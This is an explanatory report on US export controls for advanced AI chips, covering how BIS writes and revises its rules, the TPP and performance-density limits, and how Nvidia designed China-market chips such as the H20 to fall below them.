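# How US export rules on advanced AI chips lead to exemptions and further rules

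## What the chip export rules control and how they are made

The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the restrictions. They began in October 2022 with a rule aimed at China. Companies still need government permission, called a license, before they send such a chip to China, but BIS has since changed the technical limits, added countries and written exemptions. It has also suspended one rule and dropped another without ever enforcing it.

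### Why chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by pointing to what the chips make possible. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous military systems, and run the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. According to BIS, China was also using AI to track its own citizens.

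Older US controls often depended on how goods would be used. An exporter needed a license if it knew, for example, that its goods would serve a missile program. BIS wrote that such uses are harder to detect under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to the defense sector. BIS was writing about Americans who help Chinese factories produce advanced chips, but the same difficulty arises when a Chinese cloud company buys the chips. If a rule controls the chip itself, the exporter does not have to guess what the buyer will do with it.

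*Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that advanced chip production depends on a small number of suppliers, some in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, for single steps or critical equipment. A government with leverage over a few firms can therefore affect most of the world's output. According to GAO, US policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. In September 2022 the national security adviser announced a new goal of keeping as large a lead as possible in fields such as advanced chips.

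### The Act, the list and the license

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the United States Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019). Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can require licenses, attach conditions to them, revoke them and create exceptions. The Secretary can also impose a license requirement on a single company by notifying it, without changing the published regulations. A final clause lets the Secretary take any other necessary step that the law does not forbid.

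Under the policy Congress attached to these powers, the government is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary. The United States Code also records Congress's view that controls work less well when only one country applies them to goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. A company that thinks BIS has ignored these principles has limited recourse, because another section of the Code exempts export controls from most of the general statute on agency procedure, including its requirements for advance notice and public comment and its provisions for court review. The President must still notify two committees of Congress before the regulations change.

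The Commerce Control List is a catalog of technical descriptions, each with a code. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A marks physical goods. The October 2022 rule added several entries, including two for AI chips and the machines built around them. Entry 3A090 covers high-performance chips, which BIS now identifies mainly by their total processing performance. Entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain those chips, so a chip stays controlled when a manufacturer builds it into a server. Some servers fall under other entries because of other features, such as encryption. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in "z" to nine such entries to cover these servers. A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, according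 to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

An entry on the list has little effect until BIS attaches a license requirement to it, which is a duty to get permission before the item goes to a particular place, person or use. The requirement for the chip entries at first covered only China and a few countries subject to anti-terrorism controls. In October 2023 BIS extended it to all countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) and to others that raise national security or missile technology concerns, except close partners. Group D:5 includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau separately.

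BIS sets out how officials decide applications in a license review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to change their minds. Under a presumption of approval, they start from consent, and under case-by-case review they start from neither. The export lawyer Cinelli (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, told a congressional commission that BIS may approve a sale despite a presumption of denial if limits on the license, a shorter term or reporting duties meet its concerns.

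A rule can change how BIS reviews license applications without changing which exports need a license, a difference that news coverage can easily miss. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license for those chips, but their chances of getting one had changed.

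BIS reviews license applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If the departments disagree, GAO explains, the case can go from an interagency Operating Committee through higher officials to the President. An executive order gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it upward. BIS can grant the license, grant it with conditions, refuse it, or return the application without action, for example because the exporter did not need a license.

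### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose that in December 2026 a company in Texas sells a hundred AI servers to a data center operator in Malaysia.

The company first has to classify the servers by comparing the chips inside them with the limits in entry 3A090. If the chips meet those limits, the servers fall under 4A090. If not, the servers may belong to a lower entry that requires a license for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and most of the remaining questions become simpler. Cinelli compares a mistake at this stage to tainted evidence in a trial, because it spoils every later decision that rests on it.

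Whether a license is required also depends on the destination. In October 2022, a shipment of these servers to Malaysia would not have needed a license because of the country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require one, because BIS judged that chips sent there run a higher than normal risk of diversion to forbidden users. The Texas company therefore needs a license unless it qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without one.

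Then the company looks at who will receive the servers. If the Malaysian operator's ultimate parent is in the United States, the new requirement for Malaysia does not apply, as long as the exporter files certain reports. If the ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, the exporter needs a license wherever the servers are delivered. The company must also search the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign firms and persons subject to extra license requirements.

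Last, the company considers what the servers are for. Under the November 2026 rule, it needs a license if it knows that the data center, wherever it is, will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. So shipping servers even to an American-owned data center in Malaysia can still require a license if the exporter knows that a Chinese AI developer will rent enough of its capacity.

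The rules still apply after delivery. If the Malaysian operator later ships the servers to Vietnam, that is a reexport, which the Act defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it sells them to another company in Malaysia or puts them to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer. US law treats both much as it treats the first shipment, but the Malaysian operator, which may never have dealt with BIS before, has to apply for any license needed.

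### Chips from factories abroad

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, largely to the designs of American firms, and a chip shipped from there straight to Shenzhen never enters the United States. BIS can regulate such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to certain goods made abroad. According to GAO, the rule can cover a good if its maker used certain US technology or software to produce it, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Under the second test, a chip can come under US law because of a machine in the factory, even if no American takes part in the sale.

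The October 2022 rule created two foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and widened an older one that applies to companies on the Entity List. The advanced computing rule originally covered goods bound for China. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule now applies worldwide and that BIS kept that scope in November 2026. A sender in Taiwan therefore faces the same questions about item, destination, recipient and use as a company in Texas, though not every chip it ships needs a license.

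One 2022 provision controls exports from China rather than to it. A Chinese firm that uses certain US software to design an advanced chip needs a license to send the design out of China, for example to a factory that will make the chip. BIS cited past cases in which chips from Chinese designers had ended up in military projects.

### Rules that take effect before the comments arrive

BIS began work on the first chip rule in the spring of 2022, its officials told GAO. It took technical advice from the Energy Department and consulted a committee of industry and government representatives, and six other departments reviewed the draft. GAO's table of agency roles lists only Commerce as drafting the rules. However, BIS's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council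 wrote the November 2026 rule.

A US agency normally publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a binding rule. BIS has instead issued most of its chip rules as interim final rules, which take legal effect before it collects comments. It released the October 2022 rule on October 7. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, and the last provisions took effect two weeks later. The public initially had until December 12 to comment.

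BIS says it does not give longer notice of new rules because buyers could use the time to stockpile. When some companies asked for more notice, BIS replied in October 2023 that a six-month delay, for example, could have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and store parts for future supercomputers. BIS acknowledged that it had published many rules as proposals during an earlier reform of export controls, but the State Department already controlled those goods, so buyers could not buy them freely before the final rules took effect.

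The argument is persuasive for a new restriction on goods that buyers can order quickly and stockpile, but it explains less about other kinds of rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was also an interim final rule, although the bureau wrote it partly to help chip factories comply and in response to requests from the public.

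BIS said in 2023 that it had also chosen this form because it expected the first rule to have some unintended effects and wanted room to correct them. It received 43 comments on that rule and later simplified the calculations in entry 3A090. Companies still object that they must obey such rules before they have had time to understand them.

BIS has also used final rules, stays and announcements. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) was another interim final rule, but the January 2026 change in review policy was a final rule, a form that does not include a request for comments. A stay keeps a rule in the regulations but suspends it for a period, as BIS did again in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). An announcement is weaker than a stay. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing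 AI chips worldwide, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty during that period about which parts still applied.

### The main rules by date

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS creates entries 3A090 and 4A090 and requires a license to send the items to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the technical limits, extends the license requirement to more countries and adds a headquarters test. |
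| April 2024 | BIS updates the October 2023 rules after public comments, as GAO reports. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds foreign direct product rules and refines the controls on advanced computing and chipmaking items. |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips. |
| January 16, 2025 | BIS publishes due diligence procedures for chip factories and for the firms that package and test chips. |
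| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and will replace it, according to Morrison Foerster. |
| September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to firms they own by 50 percent or more. |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for one year, a period it later extends to January 10, 2027. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. |
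| May 2026 | BIS issues guidance on the license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for data centers that rent significant computing power to such companies, adds five countries to the license requirement and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

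## Why one rule leads to another

Most of the chip rules since October 2022 respond to an earlier one. A follow-on rule is any rule, guidance document, exemption, suspension or repeal that BIS issues because of how an earlier rule worked or how people reacted to it. Some follow-on rules correct BIS's mistakes, and others respond to actions by companies or foreign governments.

### Five kinds of follow-on rule

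BIS issues a correction when a rule's text does not match what it meant to write. In October 2023 it gave one pressure value for chipmaking equipment as 13.33 kilopascals instead of 13.33 pascals, a thousandfold difference. It fixed the unit in April 2024.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues a clarification, it tells exporters how it reads a rule without changing what the rule covers. In April 2024, for example, BIS explained that "production" of equipment already included building one item into another.

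An exemption lets some shipments go ahead without an individual license. BIS can write it as a license exception, which has conditions, or as an exclusion, which keeps an item, person or use outside the license requirement. License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in October 2023, lets exporters send certain chips to China if they notify BIS at least 25 days ahead and BIS does not tell them to apply for a license. The exception does not cover the most powerful data-center chips.

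An extension applies export controls to new items, places, persons or uses. In November 2026, for example, BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to the license requirement. A reversal withdraws a rule, as when BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. A suspension temporarily stops a rule from applying, and BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule until January 10, 2027.

BIS does not sort its documents this way, and a single document can contain several kinds. It announced the April 2024 rule under the title *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* (2024), but the rule also restored controls on some goods and created a new license requirement. In *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR*, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) complained on behalf of US chip companies that some of the "clarifications" widened the controls.

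### Loopholes, exemptions and evasion

A loophole is a legal way to defeat a rule's purpose while complying with its text. An exemption is a deliberate decision by BIS to allow a shipment. Evasion is breaking the rule, usually by concealing something.

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants computing power from servers that an American firm sold to a data center in Malaysia. Openly renting time on them in 2024 would generally have broken no chip rule. BIS could close that loophole only by writing a new rule, as it did in November 2026. If the Malaysian operator had instead promised to keep the servers and then shipped them to Shenzhen without a license, it would have broken existing rules. BIS would have needed investigators and evidence, and a new rule would have added little. If the servers had reached the operator under a license exception, BIS would have had to decide whether to keep the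 exception and on what conditions.

The boundary between a loophole and evasion is disputed. The Export Control Reform Act forbids actions taken "with intent to evade" the rules. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, BIS had long read this as a ban on deception and left companies free to arrange their business so that no license requirement applied. The association cited two large settlements. In 2013 the Texas oil services company Weatherford agreed to pay $100 million after it disguised shipments to Iran, Syria and Cuba, falsified invoices and removed American labels from its products. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled 96 counts of evasion after using front companies to get American goods to Iran and North Korea.

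In April 2024 BIS seemed to go further. It wrote that an equipment maker that restructures its supply chain to avoid a license requirement still needs the license, and that going ahead without one "indicates an attempt to evade". BIS said it would continue to allow the "established legitimate" practice of building American parts into foreign products. The association asked how anyone would tell the two apart. It compared openly planning around a license requirement to openly planning around a tax, and argued that BIS has no jurisdiction over a supply chain from which a company has removed every item and person under US control.

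The association represents companies that gain from a narrow reading, and two settlements show what BIS had charged in the past, which may be less than the statute allows. But both companies in those settlements hid what they were doing, and BIS offered little to show that openly moving a supply chain is the same offense. If BIS can punish a workaround under its existing rules, it has less reason to write new ones, and companies have to guess which business plans it will consider legitimate.

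### Precision in advance or judgment afterwards

Legal scholars know this trade-off as the choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves an official to work that out afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for officials to apply afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can find out what it means at little cost. Precision is therefore most worthwhile when the same question comes up often, because the government works out the answer once and everyone else can use it.

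Kaplow separated this choice from the choice between simple and detailed laws. Critics often say that rules catch too much or too little, but when a simple rule does so, its simplicity is part of the reason. A lawmaker can add categories and exceptions to a rule and still fix its content in advance. BIS has often done this with the chip entries, which makes the text longer and creates more places for errors.

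The numerical limits in entry 3A090 are rules in Kaplow's sense. It takes more judgment to decide whether a data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies, which is the test in the November 2026 rule. Case-by-case license review requires even more judgment, although the official decides before the shipment.

That timing is one reason the analysis fits chip exports badly. A court that applies a standard after the fact can fine a careless driver and deter the next one, but a fine does not recover a chip that has already reached China. Licensing lets officials judge an export before it happens, but this causes delays.

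Kaplow's case for precision also assumes that a rule stays right long enough to justify the work of writing it, and that many people will use it. Chip performance changes quickly, and manufacturers can redesign a chip to fall below a published limit. Chip export rules also apply to far fewer decisions than traffic laws do. BIS predicted that the October 2022 controls would bring in 1,700 extra license applications a year, and later reported receiving fewer in the first year. But each decision can involve a great deal of money, so companies still have a strong interest in knowing beforehand what the rules allow.

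### Rule, avoidance and new rule

Kaplow helps to explain how BIS chooses the form of a rule. The economist Edward Kane, who studied American banking, proposed an explanation for why one rule follows another. He called it the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's pattern of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. His slides for a Chicago conference, *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane 2011), label regulation the thesis, avoidance and lobbying the antithesis, and re-regulation the synthesis, which then becomes the next thesis. Lobbying belongs with avoidance because a company can escape a burden by persuading the government to lift it as well as by finding a way around it.

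Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, set out when avoidance wins. Suppose a law forbids a bank to offer two products together, although producing them jointly would be cheaper. Let C(X1, X2) be the cost of joint production, C1(X1) + C2(X2) the cost of producing them separately, and Ca the cost of getting around the law. Companies will get around it when

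C(X1, X2) + Ca < C1(X1) + C2(X2).

In Kane's numerical example, joint production costs 8, separate production costs 10 and avoidance costs 3. Avoidance would save 2 and cost 3, so the law holds. New technology then lowers the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. Avoidance now saves 3 and costs 2, so the law fails although its wording has not changed. A chipmaker would compare the profit from a market the rules have closed with the cost of a new design or a new route to the buyer.

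Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, also proposed that bank managers on average adapted more efficiently than the agencies that supervised them, so fast and uncertain change could overwhelm traditional regulation. The 1984 paper attributed the agencies' disadvantage to the short time horizons of their politically appointed heads and the political constraints those heads faced.

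Several of Kane's premises do not carry over to chips. American banks could choose their regulators by choosing a charter and a state. Kane counted as many as 120 of these regulatory "micro-climates", and agencies competed to attract banks. An American chip designer cannot pick a more lenient export agency, and the foreign direct product rule covers many of its chips even when they are made abroad. The nearest equivalent to a more lenient regulator is a foreign supplier outside US control. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that equipment makers in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could still sell some unlisted tools to advanced Chinese factories when American companies could not.

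Kane also treated avoidance as a partial remedy, because an easy way around a wasteful restriction limits the waste. That reasoning applies to export controls only if they serve no purpose. If BIS is right about the military uses of these chips, an easy workaround allows the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

The premise that the regulator is slow fits worst, because BIS can put its rules into force without waiting for public comments. Because BIS wrote quickly, it had to issue some of the follow-on rules to correct its own text, which had nothing to do with companies avoiding the rules.

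### The correction of April 2024

On October 17, 2023, BIS released two long rules, one on advanced computing and one on chipmaking equipment. On April 4, 2024, it published a third rule to correct them.

The most consequential error concerned the "z" paragraphs for servers and other goods containing restricted AI chips. Entry 4A003 covers certain powerful computers. Under the older national security controls, exporters needed a license to send them anywhere except Canada, unless a license exception applied. In October 2023 BIS moved the versions with a restricted AI chip into a z paragraph and applied only the newer regional controls to them. Those controls covered China and other countries of concern but not close partners. Adding a restricted AI chip to such a computer therefore reduced the number of countries for which it needed a license. The following April, BIS restored the older grounds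 for control in twelve entries.

BIS also had to keep the repair from creating new problems. It did not want a company to put an AI chip into, say, an encryption device to qualify for the exceptions written for chips, so it required exporters of encryption goods to meet the conditions of the older encryption exception as well. It also did not want the z paragraphs to take away exceptions that companies were already using for friendly destinations, so it added a note preserving those exceptions.

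Another error left a gap in entry 4A090. BIS had meant paragraph 4A090.b to cover computers containing the less powerful of the two classes of chip in 3A090, but had left it empty and marked "reserved". The October text made these computers eligible for License Exception NAC even though the control it would exempt them from did not yet exist.

The equipment rule had a similar gap. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, needs masks made from specially coated blanks. BIS had mistakenly left these blanks out of several controls, including the limits on what Americans may do to support Chinese chipmaking, and then restored them.

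Besides restoring what BIS had intended, the rule added a license requirement for indirect exports. The requirement applies when an exporter knows that its product will go into a foreign-made component and that the component will go into chipmaking equipment developed or produced by a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The rule also eased some terms. Under two of the controls, BIS moved license applications for less sensitive chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It also split off part of NAC as a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which doesn't require notice for shipments to many countries outside Group D:5.

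Exporters had little time to adjust, because the rule took effect on the day of publication. Goods already on the dock or on their way to a port could leave under the old terms until May 6, after which they needed a license. A company that had spent the winter classifying its products under the October text had to check them again and apply for licenses for goods it had been free to ship.

BIS did not estimate what the revisions would cost, and the paperwork estimates it published in April were for the October 2023 rule. A law-firm alert on JD Supra called the repeated revisions costly to taxpayers and said they made consistent compliance difficult, but it gave no figures either. The Semiconductor Industry Association said unclear text could distort the market, because companies with similar products can read it differently and take different approaches to compliance.

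The correction also introduced an inconsistency. BIS appeared to remove certain ordinary masks from a list of exceptions in its explanation but kept them in the regulation itself, so sellers of those masks could not be sure whether they needed a license. The association asked BIS to resolve this, and understood that another rule of "corrections and clarifications" was already coming.

### The case against haste

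Seven weeks after the correction, Cinelli presented the rules of October 2022, October 2023 and April 2024 to the congressional commission as a case study in reactive rulemaking. In her account, BIS issued a rule first and then learned from the comments that its text was vague and hard to apply. It rewrote the rule, then had to correct the rewrite. She said the burden on industry and universities was worst when BIS reversed course and controlled goods whose export it had previously allowed. She saw a wider pattern in US export law of dealing with problems only after they become critical.

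Cinelli gave the commission BIS's reply, reporting that Alan Estevez, the under secretary who then ran the bureau, had told a Washington think tank that the government considered swift and unilateral action essential. Japan and the Netherlands, home to important makers of chipmaking equipment, were not ready to adopt matching controls in October 2022, and BIS chose to go ahead without them. Cinelli called the decision understandable.

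Her case study shows that haste did harm, but not that waiting would have done less, because nobody knows how much Chinese buyers would have stockpiled during a longer consultation. The argument that BIS had to act quickly is stronger for the first rule than for the second, because by October 2023 BIS had had a year and a set of public comments to work with. The z paragraph error loosened controls mainly on sales to friendly countries, and an outside reader could have spotted it by comparing the old and new entries. BIS could have shown the classification tables to a few technical advisers in confidence without warning Chinese buyers.

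Cinelli's remedies were mostly about information. She wanted Congress to authorize a single control list and a single list of restricted parties across agencies. She also wanted the government to tell industry more about risky companies and the reasons for its licensing decisions. Those steps would reduce mistakes by exporters, but they would do less about a drafting error inside BIS or a chip designed to fall just below a limit.

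### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States went through a similar sequence earlier with whole computers. In the 1990s it measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required export licenses above a limit that depended on the destination. A policy that the Clinton administration announced in October 1995 put China in the third of four tiers of countries, with Russia, India and others. Without an individual license, a civilian buyer in China could receive a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and a military buyer up to 2,000. The government then raised the civilian limit five times.

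| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in China's tier |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, mainly because ordinary business computers kept reaching it. Officials argued that they could not control computers that manufacturers sold in large numbers through many dealers. Buyers could also link several permitted machines into a more powerful system. Congress tried to slow the increases in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in China's tier. It also made the President wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that figure. GAO later criticized the 2002 increase for resting on too little analysis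 of the risks to national security.

In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance because MTOPS ranked modern machines poorly, especially those built from many ordinary processors. The new measure counts high-precision calculations and weights them by type of processor. BIS set the first limit for China's tier at 0.75 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion such calculations per second).

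If chips follow the same course, any fixed limit will cover more ordinary products each year until BIS raises it, changes the measure or exempts the products it never meant to cover. BIS already changed the measure once, in October 2023. The problem of linked machines also applies to chips, because a limit on each chip does not limit how many weaker chips a buyer connects.

Officials' argument for raising the computer limits is so far weaker for AI chips. Many companies could assemble a business server in 2000, but the most advanced AI chips still come from a few designers and factories. The precedent suggests watching how soon chips powerful enough to be restricted appear in mass-market products, and how soon Chinese factories can make them in volume. BIS can also loosen controls without raising the performance limit, as it did in January 2026, when it kept the license requirement but relaxed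 its review of applications.

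## Performance limits and the chips designed to fall below them

The computer limits of the 1990s applied to each machine separately, so buyers could link several. In October 2022 BIS tried to address linking by controlling chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company whose chips AI developers use most, soon had two products for China that were just as powerful but exchanged data more slowly.

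### Computing power and transfer rate

Entry 3A090, as the Bureau of Industry and Security first wrote it, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to be able to transfer data to and from other chips, excluding working memory, at a total rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Its computing power also had to reach 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. AI chips typically process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes the two speeds comparable. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

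The transfer rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle. Requiring both conditions also kept fast gaming chips out of the entry, because their connections to other chips are slow.

Nvidia's two leading data-center chips met both conditions. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which comes to 4,992 (312 × 16). It also lists a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink, the direct connection between Nvidia chips. The newer H100 comes to about 15,832, and Nvidia lists its NVLink rate as 900 gigabytes per second.

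To keep selling in China, Nvidia launched the A800 and the H800. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe them as basically identical to the A100 and H100 except for slower links and, in the H800, weaker performance on the 64-bit calculations that scientists use. Nvidia cut NVLink to 400 gigabytes per second on both chips. The rule counted every connection, so the total also included the standard link to the rest of the server, which carries 64 gigabytes per second on the A800 and 128 on the H800. This brought the totals to 464 and 528, both under the limit of 600.

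Nvidia could have cut computing power instead, since the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions. That would have meant giving up about 4 percent of the A100's computing power and about 70 percent of the H100's. Using a slower link let Nvidia keep each chip's full computing power.

The slower link did not hinder Chinese developers much. A year later BIS wrote that some chips that the first rule did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and wrote software to work around the limited bandwidth. Not every company has engineers who can do that, but China needed only a few such companies.

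### The formula of October 2023

BIS removed the transfer rate from entry 3A090 in October 2023, as the National Law Review's summary noted. But in its published answer to one commenter, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter". Exporters have to follow the revised entry, which contains no transfer rate.

The new entry rests on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

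MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these computations make up most of the chip's work when it runs an AI model. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why there is a 2 in the TPP formula. The exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

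The old scale produced similar numbers but left more room for disagreement. Commenters told BIS that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation" and asked for a formula. They also pointed out that a programmable chip has no fixed computing capability until someone configures it. BIS considered writing a practical guide, then decided with its technical advisers to simplify the text.

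Bit length had been ambiguous too. The 2022 rule used the longest input or output of an operation. Nvidia's chips can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results at 32 bits, so an exporter could have argued about whether the bit length was 16 or 32. Since October 2023, only the inputs to the multiplication have counted.

BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Only processor silicon made with non-planar transistors counts toward the area. These transistors rise above the silicon's surface, and manufacturers use them in more advanced processes. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by attaching a large, cheap piece of silicon made with older planar transistors.

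| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

A data-center chip stays out of the entry if its TPP is under 1,600. If its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400, it stays out if its density is below 3.2, and between 2,400 and 4,800, if its density is below 1.6. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centers comes under the entry only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Exporters can send chips in the "b" paragraphs, and the more powerful gaming chips, to China after notifying BIS.

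According to BIS, the density limit stops buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller data-center chips that are equally powerful in total. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,300 on 300 square millimeters of silicon would have a density of 7.7, so 3A090.a.2 would cover it. A limit of 4,800 on TPP alone would not, even though two of these chips nearly match one chip at that limit.

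A designer can lower a chip's performance density by using more silicon, but silicon is expensive. To sell a data-center chip with a TPP just under 4,800, a company would need about 3,000 square millimeters of advanced silicon, nearly four times the area of an H100. Density does not matter for chips with a TPP below 1,600, and ten chips just under that line have the combined TPP of one H100. BIS has made it more expensive to combine small chips, but buyers can still do it. TPP covers a single chip, unlike BIS's older measure for computers, adjusted peak performance, which adds up the processors in a machine.

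### Four Nvidia chips against the limits

Exporters calculate TPP from the highest figures the manufacturer advertises, but the headline number on a data sheet is often twice the one they should use. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero, a pattern called structured sparsity, and this doubles the advertised rate. BIS counts only "dense" calculations, which include the zeros. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with sparsity, so exporters use 989.5 trillion to calculate TPP. The 8-bit figure, also halved, gives the same TPP.

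| Chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Silicon area | Density | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Yes, paragraph a |
| H100 | 989.5 trillion at 16 bits | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Yes, paragraph a |
| H20 | 148 trillion at 16 bits | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | No |
| RTX 4090D | 588.5 trillion at 8 bits | 4,708 | 609 mm² | 7.7 | No, as a gaming chip |

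The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the chips they are based on, so the new limits covered them. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, using the same silicon as the H100 but with much of the processing capacity switched off. FPSBench's *NVIDIA H100 SXM5 94 GB* gives the area of that silicon as 814 square millimeters. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 line. Had it reached 2,400, its density of 2.9 would have put it in 3A090.b.1. At its actual TPP the density limit is 3.2, and the H20 stays below that only because its silicon is so large. A chip with the same TPP and an area smaller than 740 square millimeters would have needed a license.

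In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. They published this on November 9, about three weeks after BIS released the rule, and expected mass production within a month. Nvidia already had samples.

The RTX 4090D is a gaming card. Its predecessor, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,284 but very slow connections to other chips, so the October 2022 test did not cover it. The RTX 4090 came under the entry when BIS dropped the transfer rate from the test. Bill Drexel of CNAS, a Washington think tank, had written in *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse* that testing computing power alone was simpler than looking for a "sweet spot" between power and transfer rate, but he warned that it could also catch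 video-game chips, a market worth $40 billion a year. Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for China by cutting the card's computing power by 11 percent, which put it back under the limit.

The same chip has a density of 7.7, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centers. Its status therefore depends on Nvidia's intentions and advertising as well as the chip's performance, but a buyer can use it in a data center regardless of what Nvidia intended or advertised.

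### Running a model on a weak chip

TPP doesn't account for a chip's memory size or memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. Bandwidth can matter more than computing power for inference (running a finished model).

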